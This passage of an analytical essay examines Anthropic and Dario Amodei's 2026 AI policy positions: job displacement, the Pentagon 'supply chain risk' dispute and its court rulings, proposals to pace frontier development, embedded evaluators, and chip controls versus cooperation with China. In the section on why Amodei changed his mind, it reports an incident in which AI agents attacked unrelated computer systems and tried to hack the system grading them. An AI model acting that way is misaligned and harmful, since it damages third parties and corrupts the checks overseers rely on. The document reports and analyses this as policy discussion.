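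Some industry leaders dismiss the warnings. Fairlie and Wu quote Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that companies were blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. In Andreessen's view, AI was not good enough to do those jobs until December 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had expected more displacement by now. Huang and Andreessen profit from enthusiasm about AI, but the employment data so far fit their view better than a forecast of imminent mass unemployment. The warning also annoyed the Trump administration, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*.

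Amodei told Axios that people who accuse him of hype should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a reason to prepare for mass unemployment, but not evidence that it will happen. In June 2026 he said that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted governments and companies to have time to respond.

Anthropic also sells the technology that Amodei warns about. He gave the 2025 interview after spending the day onstage promoting Claude's ability to write code, and employers who hear his warning that AI can replace junior staff also learn what they could save. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction and said workers were still slightly better off for the warning. He says Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with the same number of people, but in January 2026 he conceded that any competitive AI company would also have to serve customers who want to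 cut costs. His support for taxing AI companies is better evidence of sincerity, though Anthropic pays nothing until a government imposes such a tax.

### What has become law

The federal government already opens capital accounts for children at birth. These accounts are the main part of Anthropic's program that exists in federal law, though Anthropic did not invent them. Anthropic wants to make them permanent and extend them to adults, starting with young people entering work and those in the most exposed occupations. The accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to let them hold shares in AI companies directly. Anthropic listed its own shares in November 2026, so index funds may buy some of them anyway.

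Wage insurance, the retention credits and automatic extensions of unemployment benefits were still proposals in early December 2026. Brookings describes early moves by the states, including requirements to keep a person involved in automated work and a "right to retraining". In June, Trump spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026), but he did not adopt Anthropic's framework. Also in June, Anthropic committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects, but at first it gave few details about how it would spend the money.

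## What limits should bind democracies and Anthropic itself?

A democratic lead in AI protects freedom only if the leading government and its AI companies do not abuse it. Amodei wants laws to stop democracies from turning AI against their own citizens, and checks on companies like his. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since reached opposite results about the label, which in late November still applied under one of the two laws the Pentagon had used.

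### Amodei's rule for democracies

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. Existing law does not always forbid them. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation people hold in public without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

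He was less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI used for strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main worry about the weapons is that very few people could control a drone army, leaving too few "fingers on the button".

The rule settles little by itself, since democracies and autocracies already use many of the same tools. Both hack foreign computers, for example, and Anthropic's terms for the US military allowed it to use Claude for that. In June 2026 Amodei made more specific proposals:

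- **Accountable weapons:** Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal panel could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the weapons themselves to seek out and obey legitimate authority.
- **No autonomous weapons at home:** The government should never use them against Americans. Ideally the ban would cover the police as well as the military.
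- **Data brokers:** US agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyze it in bulk. Congress should close this loophole.
- **Equal AI:** Anyone facing a legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's in that case.

The data-broker proposal would be the easiest to write into law, because it bans a specific purchase. A right to equal AI would be much harder to guarantee, because a tax agency could run a thousand copies of a model for a month while a taxpayer uses the same model for an evening. The right also wouldn't help people under secret surveillance, who don't know that the government is acting against them.

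Training weapons to recognize legitimate authority has a different drawback, because whoever trains the model, possibly a private company, would help decide which orders it obeys. The Pentagon had already made a similar complaint about Claude.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and entered a defense agreement in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

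That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

In another dispute, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and the Pentagon took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Media reports connected the episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told officials that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

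On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

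The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the designation formal on March 3.

The Pentagon did not treat Claude as an urgent danger. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Two weeks later the US military was still using Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

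### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Procurement law (Section 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, by 2–1 |
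| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful (September 25, 2026) |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Status in late November | Set aside | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The courts differed partly because the two laws have different definitions. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law, but held that the broader one requires no bad motive. The majority thought the broader definition was met because Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

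On this reading, the law could cover nearly any AI developer, since all developers shape their models through training. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off models the military was already running, after the company showed that it could not change those models or see how the military used them.

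The courts disagreed more directly about the government's motive. The appeals court's explanation fits the decision to remove Claude from military systems, because a buyer may insist on its terms, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's finding of retaliation explains that more convincingly. She cited Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and noted that the only memo giving the government's reasons was written after the first announcements.

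On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

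Even if Anthropic wins, the military might not return as a customer. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was close to replacing Claude in all its classified work.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argues that a vendor should have no veto over lawful military decisions because, unlike an elected government, it does not answer to voters. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) raised a practical problem as well, saying that both of Anthropic's categories had large gray areas and that the military could not negotiate every use with a company. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, that was a bad arrangement, because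 a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. The appeals court majority deferred to the government, saying that the president and the secretary must decide how to "balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

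Anthropic replies that it has never claimed the right to make military decisions or tried to limit its technology's use on a case-by-case basis. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic also complains that the law permits too much surveillance. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon can already collect information on Americans, from social media posts to concealed carry permits, under laws that do not account for AI.

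The Pentagon is right that a company should not write a country's surveillance law, but Anthropic could turn down a sale without writing the law, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked. The danger lies in punishing a company for refusing. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If every supplier faces that choice, contracts will no longer restrain the government.

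Anthropic's limits on military use were never a strong restraint. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Even if they were good, a later government could find a less demanding supplier. Only laws like those Amodei proposed in June would bind the military whichever model it used.

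### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Amodei worries that it will soon be unsafe to fully trust either governments or companies with AI, and he wants checks on both. One check he offers is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees can resist investors who want to put profit first. But the public can't elect or remove the trustees, and the co-founders control most other stockholder votes. This leaves control of Anthropic with a few people, which is the same concern Amodei raises about drone armies.

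In January he had also suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. Outsiders would need a way to check these promises, especially the one about computing power, which a company could secretly break.

Anthropic's choice of investors is a harder test. WIRED's "Leaked Memo: Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All" (July 2025) reported that Amodei had told staff Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich "dictators". He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was a "difficult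 principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September.

Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over technology. He still opposed building large AI training centers in the Gulf and wanted to refuse if investors demanded them. The distinction is reasonable, because a small shareholder cannot seize a data center or copy a model. But he admitted that investors gain soft power when a company hopes for more of their money later. His argument also resembles Nvidia's case for selling chips to China, which he rejects. Both rest on the claim that a responsible American company must accept a bad customer or investor to stay ahead. That claim is a weaker excuse for Anthropic now that it has listed its shares and can raise money from the public.

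### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

Limits on governments and companies assume that people remain in charge of both. In "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" (November 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose companies compete with Anthropic, argued for keeping humans in charge.

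Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI". He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is clear for a car but not for much of what governments do. An AI that decides one veteran's benefit claim is completing a task, but an AI that decides every claim is in effect setting policy. Anthropic has suggested using AI for veterans' health care and Social Security backlogs. A better test may be whether people can still check and reverse the AI's decisions. Amodei's proposal for weapons with an off switch already takes this approach.

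### Is an American lead a democratic lead?

The dispute with the Pentagon partly supports Amodei's trust in democratic safeguards. Anthropic sued the defense secretary, kept criticizing the government, and won one of its two cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan. A Chinese AI company probably couldn't challenge the CCP like this.

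But both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither limits what the military may do with AI. Amodei's proposed coalition would require members to adopt safeguards similar to his four. When he published that condition in June, US agencies could still buy Americans' data in bulk, so the United States, which would presumably lead the coalition, did not meet the condition.

Citizens of other democracies have even less protection. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and its military terms allowed foreign intelligence work. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Amodei's coalition would leave each country full authority over its own affairs, so it offers no obvious way to restrain the strongest member.

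Allies have some leverage, because American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory chips. They could make their help with export controls conditional on reliable access to American models and on limits to the surveillance of their citizens. They could also restrict how their own governments use AI, whichever country built it.

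## How could the United States slow down and still lead?

A slowdown uses up lead time, so the United States could slow down and still lead if it slowed by less than its lead over China, or if it lengthened that lead first. Since September 2026 Amodei has wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly while the US government tightens the export controls. The waiting period he proposes for new models would delay the most capable AI by perhaps two to five months. The present lead may be just long enough to cover that delay, but it would not cover the "extra year or two" that he says could greatly reduce the danger.

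### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing frontier models. Its signers included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Gizmodo. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or hacking. He compares studying their risks to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

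Amodei was still skeptical in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, by denying their rivals chips for a few years and using the time gained to build AI more carefully.

By September he wanted more than that. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. METR's later assessment of Anthropic supports this. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. Without being asked to, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work.

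The incident injured no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he does not treat this one as a single company's failure. He also thinks extra time would be useful in a way it was not in 2023, because researchers can now learn a great deal from studying how models misbehave.

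### The July petition

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a petition that employees of frontier AI companies published on July 28. More than 1,200 people had signed within two days, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. Willison lists Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the problem that the petition's signers had in mind. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, so they all keep going. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei's essay called for a slowdown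 six weeks later.

### Embedded evaluators

The essay sets out three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key to any agreement on pacing, because no company will slow down unless it can verify that its competitors are doing the same. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

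Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its client's fraud.

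METR's record so far is better than Karpf feared. It took no payment for its October assessment, and it concluded before Anthropic did that the company might have crossed a safety threshold. But Anthropic redacted key evidence from the assessment, and only its own promise obliges it to let the evaluators stay. So Karpf's point about government force is still a good one, and by November Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

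### Coordination and the antitrust problem

Amodei also wants frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay on the day he published it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier.

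According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), the companies had not yet agreed on what "paced" development means or how to check compliance. The term could mean a limit on what models can do or on how much computing power goes into research. The government would also have to remove legal barriers to cooperation and bind companies that refused to join, but President Trump had indicated that he was not interested.

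The main legal barrier is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. If three AI companies agreed that each would wait three months before using a new model in its research, their customers would get better models later than they would under competition. A court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if everyone's motive was safety. An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages companies from working together on safety. It quotes one leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. Companies would have to discuss a conditional promise like this with each other before it could take effect.

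AI companies have asked for an exemption, a request that Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption would let the largest companies discuss when to release products, which could protect their profits as well as the public. A narrow exemption could cover safety tests and the timing of training but not prices or customers. Congress could also avoid the problem by ordering every developer to wait, because the companies would then not need an agreement.

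### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary oversight. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

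Amodei wrote in November that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The Accord's audits may be similar, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The five principles

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

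1. **Risk assessment:** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. The government can block a public release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company has to admit them.
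4. **A speed limit:** A company has to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing:** An agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework dealt mainly with models that companies release. The new principles also cover unreleased models, because these can also go wrong or be stolen. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a license to train, and calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

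The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data or makes chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human involvement, and that successor might build the next. Amodei thinks this could become possible soon and that no company should do it. His waiting period is meant to separate the two by giving people time to study a new model before it influences the next one.

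In September, Amodei had two ideas for the pacing principle: limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or setting capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. But thresholds require somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough, whereas an inspector can measure computing power without making that judgment.

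He also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with the states free to go further in most areas. As in the June framework, obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this voluntarily. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

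Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic gives up commercially, but its delay by itself does little to reduce the US lead over China, because that lead depends on the best American model, whichever company builds it. OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had paused training its most capable models in September. It also called for shared limits on AI capabilities, but its essay, unlike Amodei's, gave the government no role in enforcing them.

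### How much lead would a slowdown use?

The number of months a company slows down is a poor guide to how much later dangerous AI will arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of a slowdown using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
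|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days (for dangerous capabilities in general) | – |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A waiting period has more effect because it applies repeatedly. Researchers always have to work with models at least two or three months old, which are much weaker than the newest ones when AI is improving quickly. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

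Suppose every American company followed the 60–90-day rule and no Chinese company did. The lead would then shrink by 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The outcome depends on which estimate of the present lead is right:

- With an eight-month lead, which is CAISI's estimate, 3 to 4.5 months would remain.
- With six months, roughly the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1 to 2.5 months would remain.
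- With three months, roughly the gap on the Artificial Analysis index, China would end up ahead by two weeks to two months.

On most estimates, the United States could wait as long as proposed and still lead, but only narrowly. A slowdown of one to two years would last several times as long as the present lead, and could erase even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

This sum probably overstates how much of the lead a slowdown would use up. If Chinese laboratories rely on distilling American models, as US officials believe, delaying better American models will slow Chinese progress too. The wait applies only to improving future models, so a company could still use a new model to find software flaws or defend networks. Time spent protecting model weights also helps preserve the lead, which a theft could end overnight.

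### How chip controls are meant to pay for it

According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Besides the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH bills, he now backs the Chip Security Act.

The simple formula t = log R / log g gives the lead, in years, that an advantage in chips provides. R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. The yearly factor g is about 4 if only training costs fall, and about 16.8 if the follower also keeps adding chips. To lengthen the lead by d years, tighter controls would have to multiply R by g^d.

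| Extra lead needed | Growth in the chip advantage if g = 4 | Growth in the chip advantage if g = 16.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 17 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | About 280 times |

Export policy can plausibly change the ratio by a factor of two or three. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power to about a third or less. Tight controls might therefore offset a 60–90-day wait. They could not offset a two-year slowdown under either assumption, because the advantage needed grows exponentially with the length of the delay.

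Timing is also a problem, because tighter controls take years to have their full effect, while a waiting period would start to use up the lead immediately. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the United States would have to draw on its existing lead for most of the slowdown.

### A gift to China?

Trump responded to the September essay by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and says there are two ways to win. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can produce the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

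Leavy makes a strong point about open-weight models. He argues that China already leads in them, and developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He reads Amodei's plan as requiring that a model's owner be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once anyone can download it. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. But a law requiring such control would in effect ban the most capable ones, and it would bind American developers but not Chinese ones.

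Leavy's claim about superintelligence depends on how long the slowdown lasts relative to the American lead. A wait of two or three months is dangerous if China is three months behind, but much less so if it is eight months behind. And if Amodei is right that badly aligned AI could soon do catastrophic damage, a country would gain little by skipping precautions to build superintelligence first.

### Or far too little?

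The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would gain much too little time. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any American lead. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, it would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. It also prefers limits on computing power for AI research over Amodei's capability thresholds.

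Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take, which nobody knows. The United States can slow down alone for a few months and still lead, but if the research takes two years, chip controls won't provide enough time, and Amodei's own figure of "an extra year or two" is uncomfortably close to that.

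In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (AEI, 2026), the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands argues that the United States can do both if Washington makes a serious effort to make China hold back too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes using the threat of throttling as leverage. Chinese restraint matters because the United States loses none of its lead in a month when both countries wait.

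## Can a democratic lead go together with cooperation with China?

The United States can stay ahead of China in AI and still cooperate with it on some risks. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions, while Washington tightened its chip rules. Anthropic wants both a lead and an agreement to slow down together. Those would be much harder to combine, because China would have to accept staying behind and neither country can yet check most of what the other does.

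### What Anthropic has said about cooperation

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei offered China a share of AI's benefits if it gave up the competition. A winning coalition would set these terms, leaving little to negotiate. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025, he supported talks on AI safety but did not expect much from them. As he understood it, American officials had already tried and had met little interest on the Chinese side. He thought convincing evidence of danger from AI might change this. In January 2026 he was still skeptical of most international cooperation on AI. He saw biological weapons as a possible exception, because dictators don't want bioterrorist attacks either.

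In May 2026 Anthropic supported safety talks with "AI experts in China, when possible". It thought such talks were most likely to succeed "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also said democracies need a lead in AI to get favorable terms from authoritarian states.

By September, Amodei wanted governments to talk too, about the speed of AI development. In the third step of his pacing plan, he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

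In November Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing. Over two years he had become much more interested in cooperation, but he had supported chip controls throughout.

### How a lead could help

Anthropic's main argument is that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will want to release models quickly and skip precautions. Governments may also hesitate to regulate for fear of losing the race. A country that is a year ahead can spend some months on testing without losing its lead.

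A lead might also give Washington leverage. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of a longer report, recommends extending the American lead to gain time to manage risks and to strengthen the US position in negotiations. China would have more reason to make concessions if it expected to lose an open race.

The argument about pressure is only half convincing, because if China fell far behind, American companies would still feel pressure from each other, and Chinese companies would feel more pressure the further behind they were. Leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to give China something in return for restraint.

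Nuclear history is also less encouraging than Anthropic's claim about talks. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up once a system of international control was in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. This suggests that a country far behind may prefer catching up to negotiating, though one case proves little and Stalin might have refused any offer.

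### How a lead could hurt

A government that expects to be permanently weaker has a strong reason to race in AI. Amodei has given Chinese leaders grounds for that fear by talking about a "runaway advantage" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who takes these phrases seriously could conclude that coming second in AI would end Communist Party rule. An American offer of cooperation would then look like a way to hold China back while the United States pulled ahead.

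Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, makes almost the same objection. He points out that Amodei accepts pacing will eventually require Chinese cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, and openly seeks to widen the American lead.

Anthropic could reply that China was racing anyway, since its main chip programs began before the export controls. This is a good reason to doubt that American restraint alone would make China stop. But it doesn't show that China would refuse a deal that limited both sides, because a country can build its own chips and still agree to limit how it uses them.

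### When would mutual restraint be stable?

A simple game shows how these arguments depend on what each government believes. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each country either restrains its AI development or races. The first number in each cell is the result's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. In this version, both governments think AI is easy to control, so they worry only about falling behind.

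| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is better for each country whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

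Now suppose both governments believe that a race could produce AI that nobody controls, and that it would harm both countries whoever built it. Let r be the expected cost of this danger to each country if at least one of them races. With r = 3, the table becomes:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States now does better by showing restraint too, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2. Mutual restraint is stable whenever r is greater than 2, the amount a country would otherwise gain by racing alone (5 − 3).

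But if China races, the United States still does better by racing (−2) than by restraining (−3). Each government therefore needs some trust in the other as well as a fear of AI. If q is the probability that the other side restrains, restraint is the better choice when:

q > 1 / (r − 1)

Each side has to be more than 50% confident in the other if r = 3, but 25% is enough if r = 5. Inspections can raise this confidence, q, and evidence that models are dangerous can raise r. But both governments have to see the danger. If China thinks r is zero, it will race, and the United States will race because it expects China to.

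A large American lead changes China's payoffs. Suppose a deal would freeze China in second place, so that mutual restraint is worth 1 to it instead of 3. With r = 3, China gets 2 by racing alone and 1 by keeping the deal, so it breaks the deal. To prevent this, Washington has to offer China something worth more than one point for complying, or lower its payoff from racing by more than one point.

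### What the critics would do differently

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark argues that racing to build AI that outperforms humans is very dangerous. He thinks companies are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it, so nobody can win the race. He wants each country to impose safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, and he expects that the CCP, like the US government, would not want to lose power to a machine.

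In the game above, this works only if a second racer adds to the danger. If disaster is just as likely with one country racing as with two, the second country gains a little by joining in. If its joining raises the expected loss by more than one point, the second country does better to hold back even when the first races. Amodei disagrees with an earlier step in Tegmark's argument, because he thinks careful companies can make the risks very small.

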